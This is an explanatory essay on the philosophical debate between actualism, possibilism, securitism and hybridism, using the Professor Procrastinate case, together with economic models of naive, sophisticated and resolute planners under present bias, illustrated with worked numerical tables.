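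Letting the question fix the options causes another difficulty, which philosophers call the *lumping problem*. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, listed from best to worst. If he didn't gamble, he would kill someone. So when the options are gambling and not gambling, actualism implies that he ought to gamble. This seems wrong even to an actualist, since the man could go to work, and if he did, nobody would die and he would get something useful done. The problem arises from lumping going to work and killing someone together as "not gambling", then judging both by the one he would choose.

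Jackson and Pargetter can point out that he ought to go to work when the options are working, gambling and killing. They can also repeat their earlier argument that if he went to work, it would be false that he would kill someone if he didn't gamble, so the duty to gamble would disappear. But the advice he gets still depends on how someone divides up the options. Critics would require an obligatory act to be better than every separate alternative, which rules out gambling. That requirement works only with a proper list of alternatives, which Goldman's and Sobel's tests are meant to supply.

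### A chance in place of a fact

All these theories assume that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would freely do. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman deny that there is such a fact. They start from the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that to act freely is to settle a question that was not settled before. If it is already true today that Procrastinate will write nothing next month, he has nothing left to settle, so his failure to write would not be free. They argue in the same way about conditionals. If it is true today that he would not write if he accepted, and he does accept, then his failure to write is again not free, but the debate is about an agent who would *freely* fail to write.

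They conclude that the standard case is impossible. Before the time comes, "Procrastinate writes" and "Procrastinate does not write" are both false, since either would be true only if the future were already settled. It can be true, though, that he has a certain chance of writing. An agent's present duty is to take whichever first free step, such as deciding to accept or to decline, has the highest expected value.

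The metaphysics here makes two strong assumptions, that the past and the laws of nature do not fix the future and that future events do not yet exist. Many philosophers think that people could be free even if both assumptions were false. They can also reply that a statement about next month may be true today only because of what Procrastinate does then, in which case its truth does not take the choice away from him.

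A planner can use this view's arithmetic without settling whether there is a fact about what it would do. Goldman assumed in 1976 that human acts are determined, but remarked that it would be fairly easy to write versions of her principles for a world of chances. Even if there is a fact about whether Procrastinate would write, he usually has to decide without knowing it.

For Procrastinate, this again gives a threshold of 0.6 for p, the chance that he writes. Given his usual habits, he ought to decline if he has fourteen free mornings and accept if he has twenty. An actualist who is certain that he would not write tells him to decline in both cases, and a possibilist tells him to accept in both.

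The table applies the same calculation to Stella, the doctor who might not give the second of two injections. The values in all three of her cases come from *Probabilism*, and the last column gives the value of starting if she has a 10 per cent chance of finishing.

| Case | Start and finish | Do not start | Start only | Chance of finishing needed | Value of starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
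| Procrastinate's review | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| First injection alone harms Bob | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | −8 |
| First injection alone kills Bob | 10 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.999 | −8,999 |
| Bob dies tomorrow unless he gets both; the first alone kills him today | 10 | −9,999 | −10,000 | 0.0001 | −8,999 |

Starting has the same value in the last two cases, but the alternative differs. When Bob would otherwise live, a 10 per cent chance of curing him cannot justify a 90 per cent chance of killing him. Cohen and Timmerman think that actualism goes wrong in the last case, because it implies that a doctor who would not finish should leave Bob to die, and that possibilism goes wrong in the case before it, because it implies that she should start.

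*Probabilism* explains why people's judgments shift between such cases, and it never requires an act that is certain to bring about the worst outcome. But it does not settle the dispute between possibilists and actualists. In the review case, they still disagree whenever p is below 0.6. When the first injection alone would kill Bob and he would otherwise live, they disagree at almost every value of p. Probabilism counts the agent's own free choices among the chances, which possibilists like Zimmerman refuse to do.

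The complaint about bad character therefore still applies in a milder form. Suppose Procrastinate has twenty free mornings and becomes slightly lazier, so that his chance of starting on each morning falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 25. Then p falls from about 0.64 to about 0.56 and he ought to decline, so a little extra laziness has released him from the job. Cohen and Timmerman reply to this kind of objection with cases in which Stella *cannot* give the second injection, and nobody has a duty to do what is impossible. But Procrastinate can still write the review on any morning he likes, even when his chance of starting is only 1 in 25.

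A defender of probabilism has to say instead that the release is correct, because a less reliable reviewer is a riskier choice for the editor. Actualists give the same answer, which is easier to accept here than in the case of the murderer who, on their view, ought to kill one person today. For the probabilist, how unreliable someone must be to escape a duty depends on what would go wrong, so slight unreliability does not excuse someone from an act when failure would do little harm. This handles decisions under uncertainty better than treating failure as certain or ignoring it.

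The calculation still treats accepting as a single act with one value of p. But Procrastinate's chance of writing could be much higher if he accepts while firmly resolving to start on the first free morning than if he accepts vaguely. Goldman revised her principle in 1978 to account for what an agent can bring about through her present intentions.

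## The view that only what the agent can now secure counts

Goldman's revision began with an example about another Jones, who is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes in the tunnel is illegal and would disrupt the traffic, but Jones is going to do it anyway. She will disrupt the traffic more if she changes lanes without accelerating than if she does both. If she accelerates without changing lanes, she will hit the truck. Given that she is going to change lanes, it seems she should accelerate.

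Suppose also that Jones won't accelerate, whether or not she changes lanes. Then it seems that she should stay in her lane. But given that she is changing lanes, it still seems that she should accelerate. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would accelerate in her own lane and crash into the truck, which is the worst thing she could do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman concluded that a moral principle should never treat what someone is freely doing at the moment as fixed. It should compare complete descriptions of what she could do at that moment. Jones has four such options, from best to worst: stay in her lane without accelerating, change lanes and accelerate, change lanes without accelerating, or stay in her lane and accelerate. She should obviously do the first.

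Portmore, in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, gives a cruder example of the same mistake. Katia is going to kill a police officer, Lazar, and take his gun. Lazar's brother will then come after her, and she will need a gun to protect herself. It would be absurd for her to conclude that she ought to kill Lazar and take his gun, since the brother will come only because of the killing. Portmore's rule is that when we judge an act, we should not hold fixed anything else the agent now controls to the same degree.

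Goldman's revised principle still treats some of the agent's later conduct as fixed, because it uses the narrower test of ability from the same 1978 essay. The principle compares only the courses of action that pass this test, each extended as far ahead as the agent's present intentions can reach, and requires the agent to take the best one.

### What makes a course of action an option

Some philosophers objected to Goldman's test because people have no direct control over their desires. It may be true that someone would do a thing if she wanted to, but she may be unable to want it. Portmore's securitism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out, takes account of this. A course of action is an option only if it passes three tests:

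1. There are intentions and background attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, that would lead the agent to follow the course if she had them now.
2. She has the capacity to form those intentions and attitudes, or to keep them if she has them already.
3. She would have them if she knew the relevant facts and responded to them as she has reason to.

The agent then compares the courses of action she can now secure, each running to the end of her life. Whether a single act is permissible or required depends on these courses, so accepting an invitation is permissible if it is part of a permissible course. Securitism therefore keeps Castañeda's principle that an agent who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.

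The intention doesn't have to cover every detail. A new student cannot intend to write about an idea she has not yet studied, but a more general intention may still lead her to finish a doctorate, and that is enough to make finishing it an option.

The third test rules out some effective methods. Suppose that at two o'clock the only thing that could make Doug eat a healthy dinner instead of pizza at six is the irrational belief that his life depends on it. Doug has no duty to believe this, so at two o'clock he has no duty to eat the healthy dinner.

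### Two professors

Portmore's test cases distinguish two kinds of unreliable reviewer. The first, Professor Malice, always does what he intends, but he dislikes the author whose book he has been asked to review and is going to decide to write an unfair review. Accepting and writing a fair review would be worth 100, declining 75, and accepting without writing a fair review −100. Simple actualism implies that he ought to decline, because accepting would in fact lead to −100. Securitism implies that he ought to accept, because if he now intended to write a fair review, he would write one.

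Professor Procrastinate, as Portmore describes him, would not write the review whatever he intended today. When the book arrived, he would put the review off week after week, indefinitely. He therefore does not have the option of accepting and writing, and he ought to decline. Malice cannot use his own bad intentions as an excuse, because he could change them now.

Some actualists would agree about Malice. The blog post *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009) discusses Angry Tony, who will beat his son badly later unless he vents his anger now by slapping a woman, Valerie. The post argues that Tony cannot now choose to hit nobody, because he will decide about his son later. Portmore replied in the comments that Tony might be able to settle the matter now. Suppose he would hit nobody if he decided to reform, but he isn't going to decide this. Then he will beat his son unless he slaps Valerie, and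 Portmore thought actualism absurdly implies that he ought to slap her. The blogger answered that reforming and sparing Valerie is one of Tony's present options, and the best one.

Actualists and securitists disagree less on this point than the exchange suggests. An actualist who compares all the complete options an agent has now, including resolutions, will reach much the same verdicts as a securitist. Possibilists disagree with both about Procrastinate.

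Portmore thinks that the usual possibilist account counts too many acts as options. Like Goldman's wide sense of ability, it counts a series of steps as an option even if the agent can form the intention for each step only when its time comes. Suppose a thousand people will die unless Safar opens a safe by entering a seven-digit combination correctly on his first try. He could enter each digit if he intended to at the right moment. But he can hold only one digit in his mind at a time, so he would fail even if someone read him the whole combination beforehand. On the usual account, opening the safe is an option for him and therefore a duty, which Portmore finds absurd.

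A possibilist could accept this and still tell Procrastinate to write. Safar's memory limits what he can do, whereas Procrastinate knows every morning what to do and doesn't do it. Safar's case seems to count more against one definition of ability than against possibilism.

Real resolutions also tend to fall between Malice's, which always work, and Procrastinate's, which never do. Suppose a Procrastinate with fourteen free mornings has a 0.51 chance of writing if he accepts vaguely, and a 0.8 chance if he accepts with a firm resolution to start on the first morning. Using the earlier values, accepting vaguely is worth 5.1, declining 6, and accepting with the resolution 8. If he can form the resolution, he ought to form it and accept.

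But the agent may not be going to make the resolution, and in that case declining is better than what he is about to do. Goldman handles this case with a secondary duty, which takes the agent's character as given. Malice's primary duty is to accept and write a fair review, and his secondary duty is to decline. For the same reason, an editor who wants to know whether a review will arrive should use the probability of 0.51 unless there is some sign that the professor has made the resolution.

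### A character that will be corrupted

An agent's options can grow as time passes. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes a man called Gifre who would eat a whole bag of cookies and make himself sick if he ate any. Resolving now to stop after one would not help, because he would change his mind once he had tasted it. But if he waited until he had eaten the first cookie and then decided to stop, he would stop. A securitist would tell him to eat none and, if he ate one anyway, to stop there. These duties don't conflict, since the second arises only if he neglects the first.

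In 2012 Jacob Ross described a case in which a duty changes even though the agent neglects nothing. In June 2011 Sally is a good person, but Satanists are about to kidnap her and put her in a school that will corrupt her. In June 2016 she will be able to behead her firstborn child, bludgeon the child to death with an axe, or spare the child. No decision she could make in 2011 would lead her to spare the child, but she can secure either way of killing. Beheading would be less painful, so securitism implies that in 2011 she has a duty to behead her child in 2016. When 2016 comes, however, she will be able to spare the child simply by deciding to, and that will then be her duty. Ross calls this the *nonratifiability problem*. Under securitism, people have duties that are certain to be reversed before the time comes to act on them, whatever they do in between.

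Under Ross's amendment, a person ought, at every moment from now on, to do the best she can at that moment, holding fixed only what is not up to her *then*. Because what Sally will be able to do in 2016 counts, it is already true in 2011 that she ought to spare her child. To remove the duty to kill, the amendment includes a condition that an act in the best course someone can secure at a given time is required only if her later intentions make no difference to whether she does it. Whether Sally kills depends on what she intends in 2016, so she has no duty in 2011 to kill.

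Cohen and Timmerman argue that the amendment's condition is met in 2011, which would bring back the duty to kill. This is hard to reconcile with the case, because Sally will be able to spare the child in 2016 if she decides to. In their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, they had accepted that Ross's view avoids the duty to kill.

Their objection is stronger against securitism without the amendment, and they support it with a less gruesome case. Suppose that if Alice declined the invitation to her ex-partner's wedding, she would play video games instead of working on her paper, whatever she decided today. The value would then be 5 instead of 15. Going to the wedding would still end in drinking and a value of −20. The best course she can secure today is to decline and play games, so she has a duty today to play games on the day of the wedding. Once she is at home, though, she will be able to work,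 and then she ought to work.

Cohen and Timmerman argue that if Alice is fully rational and foresees this, she cannot even decide today to play games, because she knows she will have decisive reason not to. Securitism would then require a decision she cannot make. A securitist might say that her duty today is only to decline and go home. Cohen and Timmerman reply that the value of going home depends on the games. If playing them were worth −100, securitism would require her to go to the wedding and get drunk.

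The securitist could answer that the games are only forecast, so they affect the value of declining but are not required. That seems the natural answer for both Alice and Sally. But it means giving up the rule that every part of a required course of action is itself required, which was one of securitism's advantages over Jackson and Pargetter's theory.

### One "ought" for duty and another for guidance

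Cohen and Timmerman's own proposal, *hybridism*, distinguishes a moral "ought" from a practical one. In the simplest version, Alice morally ought to do what possibilists say, which is to accept the invitation and stay sober. She practically ought to follow the best course if she can now ensure that she will. If she can't, she practically ought to take the least bad course that she can ensure, which in her case is to decline. Timmerman (2019) describes the view as possibilist about what makes an act right and actualist about how to decide.

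Professor Malice morally and practically ought to do the same thing, since he can ensure a fair review by intending one now. Procrastinate, however, morally ought to accept but practically ought to decline. Timmerman and Cohen say that someone sometimes practically ought to do a wrong act now to prevent himself from doing a worse one later.

This gives Procrastinate clear advice, which Jackson and Pargetter's two duties did not. It also explains how he can be right to decline and still owe the student an apology. But it doesn't settle the dispute between the two sides. Goldman thinks that if Procrastinate cannot secure the review, he does nothing wrong by declining, while the hybrid view implies that he does wrong. The hybrid view therefore agrees with the possibilists about moral duty, though its practical "ought" is close to the securitist's test.

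Hybridism also has the same problem as possibilism in the case of Lazy Larry. It implies that he practically ought to read the essays that would get him to donate, but that reading them would still be morally wrong. Distinguishing the practical "ought" from the moral one is useful because judging a person and advising him are different tasks, but each side can still say that the other has misdescribed moral duty.

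### Fixed vices and other people

Securitism handles some of actualism's worst cases well. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. If he could prevent all the deaths by making a firm decision now, then under securitism he ought to make that decision rather than kill the one. But if no decision he could make today would hold, killing one person may be the best course he can secure. Timmerman objected in 2015 that securitism can therefore require terrible acts, even of someone who will be free not to kill anyone tomorrow.

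In *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015), Vessel makes the related objection that securitism demands far more of virtuous people than of vicious ones. Vessel also argues that the theory fails to recognise moral vice in a wide range of cases. Under securitism, for example, Procrastinate fulfils his duty by declining, although only his own vice prevents him from doing better.

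Vessel also questions how Procrastinate could sincerely intend to write the review if he knows that he won't. Portmore answers that he could if he were irrational enough. This makes it awkward to test Procrastinate's options by asking what would happen if he intended to write, at least when he knows himself well.

Securitists reply to the complaint about vice by comparing a person's later self with somebody else. Portmore imagines that Procrastinate undergoes a process, such as teletransportation, that preserves his psychology but may or may not produce a numerically different person. Call the professor before the process Pre and the one after it Post. Pre receives the invitation, and Post will receive the book and never start the review, whatever Pre does. On the usual possibilist account, Pre ought to accept if Post is the same person and decline if Post is someone else. Portmore finds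 this strange, because what matters is whether the book gets a review, and Pre cannot get Post to write one in either case. He credits Woodard with first noticing that possibilists treat an agent's future self differently from other people in this way.

A possibilist can reply that identity matters because Pre will have to answer for the failure if Pre and Post are the same person. But having to answer for it gives Pre no extra power to prevent it now.

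The comparison also helps with the murderer. If his later self counts as a stranger, a rule against killing one person to stop a stranger from killing ten also forbids him to kill anyone today. Securitists can adopt such a rule, because limiting a person's options to what he can secure doesn't settle how to rank them. A securitist who only counts deaths has to say that the murderer should kill, but would say the same if a stranger were going to kill the ten, so the terrible verdict comes partly from the way of ranking outcomes.

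It does not answer Vessel's point that vicious people get lighter duties. On that point, securitists have to accept that someone whose resolutions fail has fewer options, as he would if he depended on an unreliable colleague. They can add that he may have other duties instead. Portmore mentions a man who will freely drink too much tonight, whatever he now intends. That man ought to arrange a lift home, just as he ought to for a friend who was sure to get drunk.

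## Naive and sophisticated planners in economics

A man who arranges a lift home because he knows he will drink too much has predicted his own conduct and planned around it. Economists were studying planners like him some twenty years before Goldman wrote about procrastinators. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who plans the best way to spread a fixed stock of spending over the coming years. He concluded that a consumer who is free to reconsider later generally won't keep to the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens.

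The trouble comes from how he discounts the future. Suppose that in 1956 he divides his spending between 1957 and 1958. If he discounts at a constant rate, 1958 matters less than 1957 by the same proportion whether he looks ahead from 1956 or from 1957, so he will still want to follow the plan when 1957 arrives. But if he gives extra weight to whatever is near, 1957 will matter more relative to 1958 once it arrives, and he will spend more that year than he intended. Strotz showed that when the discount depends on how far away a date is, only a constant rate guarantees that people will keep to their plans.

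Strotz calls a consumer who fails to notice that he won't stick to his plan a "spendthrift". One who notices can *precommit* by removing later options, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him up before they reached the Sirens, or by attaching a penalty to them. If he can't, he can use what Strotz calls *consistent planning* and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

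### The β model

Most later work uses a simpler kind of discounting, in which the present has full weight and a single factor β, below 1, multiplies everything after it:

value now = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …).

Here u₀ is the benefit in the present period, u₁ the benefit in the next, and so on, with costs counted as negative. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation values later ones, and David Laibson applied it to individuals in the 1990s. The full version also includes an ordinary constant discount, left out here because it causes no reversals.

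O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) gives the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. If people give future hours 0.8 times the weight of present ones (β = 0.8), then in February the job feels like 5.6 hours on the first date and 6.4 on the second, so everyone chooses 1 April. When 1 April comes, the seven hours count in full while the eight still feel like 6.4, so they put the job off.

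Such a person's behavior over several periods also depends on how she expects to behave later. A *naive* planner, or naif, believes that she will have no present bias from the next period on, as if her future β were 1. A *sophisticated* planner, or sophisticate, knows her true β and correctly predicts what she will do. In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), O'Donoghue and Rabin added the *partly naive* planner, who knows that she will be biased but underestimates how much. If her true β is 0.5, she might believe that it will be 0.7. All these planners have the same preferences and differ only in their forecasts of their own behavior.

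### A report and four films

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's first example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so she gives up 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of enjoyment depending on when she writes it. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever week she chooses, so it doesn't affect her choice. An unbiased person writes the report in week 1, when she gives up only 3 units.

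Let β be ½ for the others. Each week they compare the full cost of writing now with half the cost of writing in the week they expect to do it if they wait.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Naif's view of waiting | Naif | Sophisticate's view of waiting | Sophisticate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (week 2) | waits | 2.5 (week 2) | waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (week 3) | waits | 6.5 (week 4) | writes |
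| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4) | waits | 6.5 (week 4) | would wait |
| 4 | 13 | none | writes | none | would write |

Each Saturday the naif plans to write the report the following Saturday, and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticate reasons backwards from the end. She sees that she would put the report off in week 3, so waiting in week 2 would mean writing it in week 4. She would rather write it in week 2, and because she can rely on doing so, she can safely wait in week 1. The film she misses is worth 5, which is 2 more than necessary but much less than the naif's 13.

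In the second example, the person has a coupon for one film and can't afford another, so she has to choose among films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Here the pleasure is immediate. An unbiased person waits for the film in week 4.

| Week | Value of going now | Naif's view of waiting | Naif | Sophisticate's view of waiting | Sophisticate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (week 4) | waits | 2.5 (week 2) | goes |
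| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (week 4) | waits | 4 (week 3) | would go |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4) | goes | 6.5 (week 4) | would go |
| 4 | 13 | none | would go | none | would go |

The naif waits until week 3, then uses the coupon on a film worth 8. The sophisticate knows that she would also use it in week 3 if she still had it. In week 2, waiting would therefore get her only the third film, which feels like 4, so she would take the second film instead. In week 1, this means that waiting would get her only the second film, which feels like 2.5, so she uses the coupon at once on a film worth 3.

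Sophisticates act sooner in both cases because they correctly predict their own behavior. This helps them with the report, because expecting to procrastinate later makes delay look worse, but hurts them with the films, because expecting to give in later removes the reason to hold out now. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that addiction may work similarly. A smoker who foresees endless postponement has a reason to quit today, but someone who is sure of getting addicted eventually may decide to start now. O'Donoghue and Rabin still expect self-knowledge to help more often than it hurts.

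Sophistication can also make someone do an unpleasant task too early. Suppose a paper would be worth 12 if written on Friday night and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, while the sport missed would be worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. But a sophisticate with β = ½ knows that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday. On Friday, she values writing immediately at ½ × 12 − 3 = 3 and writing on Sunday at ½ × (18 − 13) = 2.5, so she writes on Friday.

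### Options that go unused

If the same paper were due on Saturday night, the sophisticate would write it on Saturday. If she has until Sunday, she writes it on Friday, although she never uses the extra day. A naif can react in the opposite way. If he could write only on Friday or Sunday, he would choose Friday, by 3 to 2.5. If he can also write on Saturday, he waits on Friday because he expects to write the next day, then waits again and writes on Sunday. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, proves that these reactions can distinguish the two types, so an observer can learn something about people's self-forecasts without asking for them. Adding an opportunity that the person doesn't take can make only a naif finish later, and only a sophisticate finish earlier.

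A better option can even stop a naive or partly naive person from acting at all. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a worker who would join a company pension plan immediately if it offered one fund. If it offers several, she decides to work out which is best, and keeps planning to do so soon. The larger the benefit she hopes for, the more effort she plans to put in, and the more tempting it is to delay. People may therefore procrastinate most over their most important goals.

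Partly naive planners don't always act at a time between the naif's and the sophisticate's. In *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) reworks the report example for someone whose true β is ½ but who believes it will be higher. If she believes it will be 0.625 or more, she writes in week 4, like the naif. If she believes it will be less than about 0.615, she writes in week 2, like the sophisticate. But if her belief lies between the two, say at 0.62, her small mistake about herself happens to cancel out her bias, and she writes in week 1, the best time. She wrongly predicts that if she waited she would write the report in week 3, and half of that week's cost, 4, is more than the 3 it costs now.

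O'Donoghue and Rabin show that any degree of naivety, however small, leads to severe procrastination in at least one situation. In a given situation, a planner avoids this if its forecast of its own behaviour is close enough to the truth. But how close it must be depends on the situation, so no margin of error is safe for every task.

### How bad the outcome can be

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, compare all such tasks at once by representing each as a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. Each point is a stage of progress, and each arrow is a step that takes some effort. At every point the planner looks for the path to the goal that seems to take the least effort, counting the effort of the next step in full and multiplying that of later steps by β. It takes one step and then works out the best path again.

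In one of their examples, with β = ½, there are three paths, whose steps cost 16, 2 and 2; 8, 8 and 8; and 8, 2 and 16. The second and third share their first step. At the start, the three paths seem to cost 18, 16 and 17, so a naive planner sets out on the second. After the shared step, the rest of the second path seems to cost 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of the third 2 + 8 = 10. The planner switches to the third path, which costs 26 in total, although the first would have cost 20.

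The worst cases have the same shape as the report problem, a chain of postponements with a direct way to finish at each stage, which Kleinberg and Oren call a fan. They show that the naif's cost can grow exponentially relative to the lowest possible cost as the task grows, and that any task where this happens must contain a large fan. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) found the exact limit in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*. If a task contains no fan with k stages, a naif's cost is at most (1/β)^(k−2) times the lowest cost. The report problem has four stages, so k is 5, and with β = ½ the limit is 2³ = 8. Each extra week would double that limit. The naif in the example incurred a cost of 13 instead of 3, a factor of about 4.3, but costs rising from 3 to just under 6, 12 and 24 would bring the factor close to 8.

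For a sophisticate the limit doesn't grow at all. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that she never pays more than 1/β times the lowest cost, however large the task is. The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose the limit holds at every later stage, and she takes a step to v when the cheapest path goes through w. Since she prefers v,

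(cost of step to v)/β + (her later cost from v) ≤ (cost of step to w)/β + (her later cost from w).

The left side is at least her actual total cost, because dividing by β only increases the first cost. Her later cost from w, on the right side, is at most 1/β times the lowest cost from w, so the whole right side is at most 1/β times the cost of the cheapest path. The limit therefore also holds at the present stage. With β = ½, her total cost is at most twice the lowest possible, and in the report example it was 5 instead of 3.

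When the planner is collecting rewards, the guarantees are reversed. The naif always gets at least β times the best possible reward, while the sophisticate may get an exponentially small share of it. In the film example, the naif got 8 out of a possible 13, which is more than one half, and the sophisticate got 3.

These are worst cases, and a naif sometimes does better than a sophisticate even when only costs are involved. The following example adds numbers to a construction by Kleinberg and colleagues. A planner with β = ½ can pay 10 today and then either 1 tomorrow or 1.9 the day after, or it can pay nothing today and 21.8 tomorrow. The naif expects to pay 10 and then 1, which feels like 10.5. It chooses this because paying 21.8 tomorrow feels like 10.9. The next day it puts off the second payment, so it pays 11.9 in all. The sophisticate foresees this delay, so the first option feels like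 10.95 and it chooses to pay 21.8. It predicts its own conduct correctly but still pays almost twice as much as the naif, because its present bias makes the large deferred payment feel smaller than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues also find that planners who underestimate their bias can do as badly in the worst case as fully naive ones, while those who overestimate it incur at most 1/β̂ times the lowest possible cost, where β̂ is the β they believe they have. A planner who must complete a costly task and is unsure of its own reliability therefore has some reason to lean towards pessimism. The film example shows why this advice doesn't apply to waiting for a reward.

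### Forecasts and duties

Kleinberg and Oren describe a project much like Procrastinate's review. Starting costs 1, finishing costs 4, and the reward for finishing is 7. With β = ½, a naif sees a total cost of 1 + 2 = 3 and a reward of 3.5, so he starts. Once he has, finishing costs 4 and the reward still feels like 3.5, so he gives up and has wasted 1. A sophisticate foresees this and never starts, although finishing the project would have left her 2 better off.

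The naif starts a project because he wrongly predicts that he will finish it. A possibilist would also say he ought to start, but because starting is part of the best course open to him. A long record of abandoned projects could therefore persuade the naif to stop starting new ones, but it would not change the possibilist's view of what he ought to do.

The sophisticate resembles the actualist, since both judge the first step by what would actually follow it. Strotz's consistent planner, who chooses among the plans he will actually follow, is also close to Sobel's agent, who chooses among the lives he can secure. But the economist's theory describes what a planner whose preferences include the bias will do. An actualist can make the same forecast without sharing those preferences.

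The difference matters in the film example. If the sophisticate waits in week 1, she will see a film worth 5 in week 2 instead of one worth 3, so an actualist who counts both films at full value will tell her to wait. The advice is the same in week 2, when waiting would get her 8 instead of 5, and in week 3, when it would get her 13 instead of 8. Her accurate forecast leads her to the worst film only because she is also biased towards the present.

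This assumes that the unbiased values are the right ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend them as what a person would want from a long-run point of view, before any of the choices is immediate. Strotz was less sure that any one point of view has authority. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who control the income from an estate in turn. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over, with favourites of his own. But the sophisticate with the coupon can see that something has gone wrong even by her own biased values in week 1. She would rather have the fourth film, which feels like 6.5, than the first, which is worth 3, but she takes the first because she can't trust herself to wait.

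### Why sophisticates pay to bind themselves

A sophisticate would therefore give up as much as 3.5 in week 1 for a way to make sure she waits for the fourth film. Making the coupon unusable on the third Saturday alone would be enough. In week 2 she would then be comparing 5 now with 6.5 for the fourth film, and would wait. Knowing this, she would wait in week 1 as well. Kleinberg and colleagues treat commitment as deleting arrows from the graph, and prove that deleting a small share of them can always greatly improve the sophisticate's worst case.

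Neither the naif nor an unbiased person would pay anything, because the naif believes he will wait for the fourth film and the unbiased person really will. So when someone pays to remove one of her own options and gets nothing else for it, economists take this as evidence that her preferences conflict over time and that she knows it.

A sophisticate wants commitment only when she expects to do something she now dislikes. In week 1 of the report example, she most prefers to write the report in week 2, and she will write it then. She therefore has no use for a device that binds her to week 2, and she would refuse one that made her write at once. Commitment gives the present self control over later selves, so it can also bind them to choices made out of present bias. Strotz notes that people sometimes precommit by going into debt for an immediate pleasure.

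A naif may benefit from a restriction he would never pay for. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who has three weeks to do two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both, and passing the course is worth 16. With β = ½, she does no project in week 1, planning to do one in each of the next two weeks. In week 2, doing one project that week and one in week 3 feels like 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both for week 3 feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In week 3, doing both projects would take 9 units of effort but the reward feels like only 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher requires the first project by the end of week 2, she does one in each of the last two weeks and passes.

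One bias can also serve as a commitment against another. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) gives the example of a customer choosing a gym membership so that she can take a yoga class worth 19 to her. A basic membership costs 1 and the class then costs 12 in money and effort, while a deluxe membership costs 4 and the class then costs 10. She counts immediate costs double, and if she gives up, she also feels a loss equal to half of what she has already spent. With the basic membership she would skip the class, because going would feel like a loss of 5 and quitting like a loss of 0.5. With the deluxe membership she would go, because going would feel like a loss of 1 and quitting like a loss of 2. A sophisticated customer therefore buys the deluxe membership, at a total cost of 14 rather than the 13 it would cost if she could rely on herself to take the class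 with the basic one.

Strotz gives more ordinary examples, such as Christmas savings clubs with low rates of return. He chose to receive his own nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He also tried to explain why people don't bind themselves more often. He thought the reason was uncertainty, because a person who removes an option may later need it if her tastes or circumstances change unexpectedly. Naivety is another possible explanation, and Freeman notes that in experiments usually only a minority of people take up commitment devices, even when they are free.

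The sophisticate with the coupon would gain from paying for a commitment device if its price, plus the risk that she would need to use the coupon on the third Saturday after all, came to less than 3.5. She would need no device if she could decide in week 1 to wait for the fourth film and then, in week 3, wait because of that decision.

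## The view that a resolution entitles the agent to count on itself

A planner who could do that would see the film worth 13, while the naif sees one worth 8 and the sophisticate one worth 3. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), called such a planner *resolute*. She adopts the plan that looks best at the start and later carries it out because she adopted it, even if by then she would rather do something else. McClennen argued that this is rational. If so, a resolute planner can take a risky first step and count on herself to carry out the rest, without spending money or effort on binding herself.

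McClennen was mainly interested in people who have no present bias but whose preferences change as a risk resolves. Suppose a woman prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Many people have both preferences. She enters a game with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second round, where she will choose between the certain $3,000 and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Beforehand she plans to gamble, because that gives her a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 overall, rather than a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. If she reaches the second round, she prefers the certain $3,000. Lotito describes resolute choice, in which she gambles as planned, as McClennen's solution to this kind of inconsistency.

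### Three planners and one review

The decision tree for Procrastinate's invitation has two choices, whether to accept and, if he accepts, whether to write. Suppose writing takes 20 units of effort on the day and later does 30 units of good. Declining does 6 units of good, also later, and accepting without writing does none. Without discounting, the three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0. But Procrastinate is biased towards the present, with β = ½, so he halves the weight of all future effort and good.

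When the invitation arrives, the effort and the benefits are all in the future. Accepting and writing feels like 5, declining like 3, and accepting without writing like 0. When he is at his desk a month later, the effort counts in full, so writing feels like 15 − 20 = −5, and not writing still feels like 0.

| Planner | Reply to the editor | At the desk | Result at full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | accepts, expecting to write | writes nothing | 0 |
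| Sophisticated | declines, expecting not to write | has no review to write | 6 |
| Resolute | accepts, expecting to write | writes | 10 |

The naive and resolute planners give the editor the same answer for the same reason. They differ only in what they do once they reach the desk, so someone who feels resolute when he accepts may turn out to have been naive.

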